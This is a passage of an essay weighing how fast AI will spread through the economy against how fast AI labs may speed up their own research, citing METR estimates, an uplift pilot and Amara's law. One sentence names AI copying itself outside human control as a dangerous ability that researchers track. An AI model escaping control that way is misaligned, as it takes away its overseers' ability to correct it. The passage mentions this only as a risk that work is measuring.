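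The lag may be shorter for AI agents than it was for electricity. Electric motors needed new buildings, whereas an agent that uses the same email, documents and programs as the staff could fit into the office as it is. But a firm still has to decide what the agent may do without permission and who is responsible for its mistakes. Agents that must work with badly kept data also face the friction that Greenstein described for every new product.

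A stronger reply is that an AI company using its own models to build better ones has almost no diffusion to wait for. It needs no customers or regulators for this, its staff know the technology better than anyone, and it gains directly from every hour saved. If this process speeds up, AI capabilities could advance far beyond what the rest of the economy has adopted. Some effects would not depend on wider adoption at all, such as AI copying itself outside human control, which Kwa and colleagues mention as one of the dangerous abilities their measure is meant to help track.

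METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR had access to internal data and staff, which no earlier outside study had. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so other researchers can't check the reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

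A small experiment points the same way. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with a number to optimise, the kind of work on which AI is strongest, and it compared two models, with no group working without AI.

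The main objection to the loop is that parts of the work may resist automation. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and none of the other half, the laboratory would work only twice as fast. Choosing which experiments to run could be one of the parts that resist, since METR found the models weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Chipmakers also needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law on its path, so progress does not speed up in proportion to research labour. However, METR's estimate is of the rate of progress itself, after any such losses.

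The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence about how slowly organisations change, but it is little help in predicting when a laboratory will build a given system. METR's evidence is relevant to that question, but it is weaker because so much of it is secret. The two sides still disagree about how much can happen before the rest of the world adopts these systems. The historical cases don't help much there, because earlier technologies such as electric motors did not design their own improvements.

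### The same saying for short and long timelines

People who expect human-level AI soon and people who doubt it both quote Amara's law or something close to it. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks put it first in a list of reasons to doubt confident talk about AI. He thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again, though they were probably underestimating it in the long term. Kurzweil used nearly the same sentence in 2001 but emphasized the long-run underestimate, and he has long expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029.

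The two men could both accept the saying because it doesn't specify when the short run begins. Someone who dates AI from ChatGPT is still in the short run and should expect disappointment, while someone who dates it from the first research programmes is well into the long run and should expect to be surprised by how much happens. Ridley's rule that expectations are about right after fifteen years has the same problem. The fifteen-year point was 1971 if we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name. It is 2027 if we count from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and 2037 if we count from ChatGPT.
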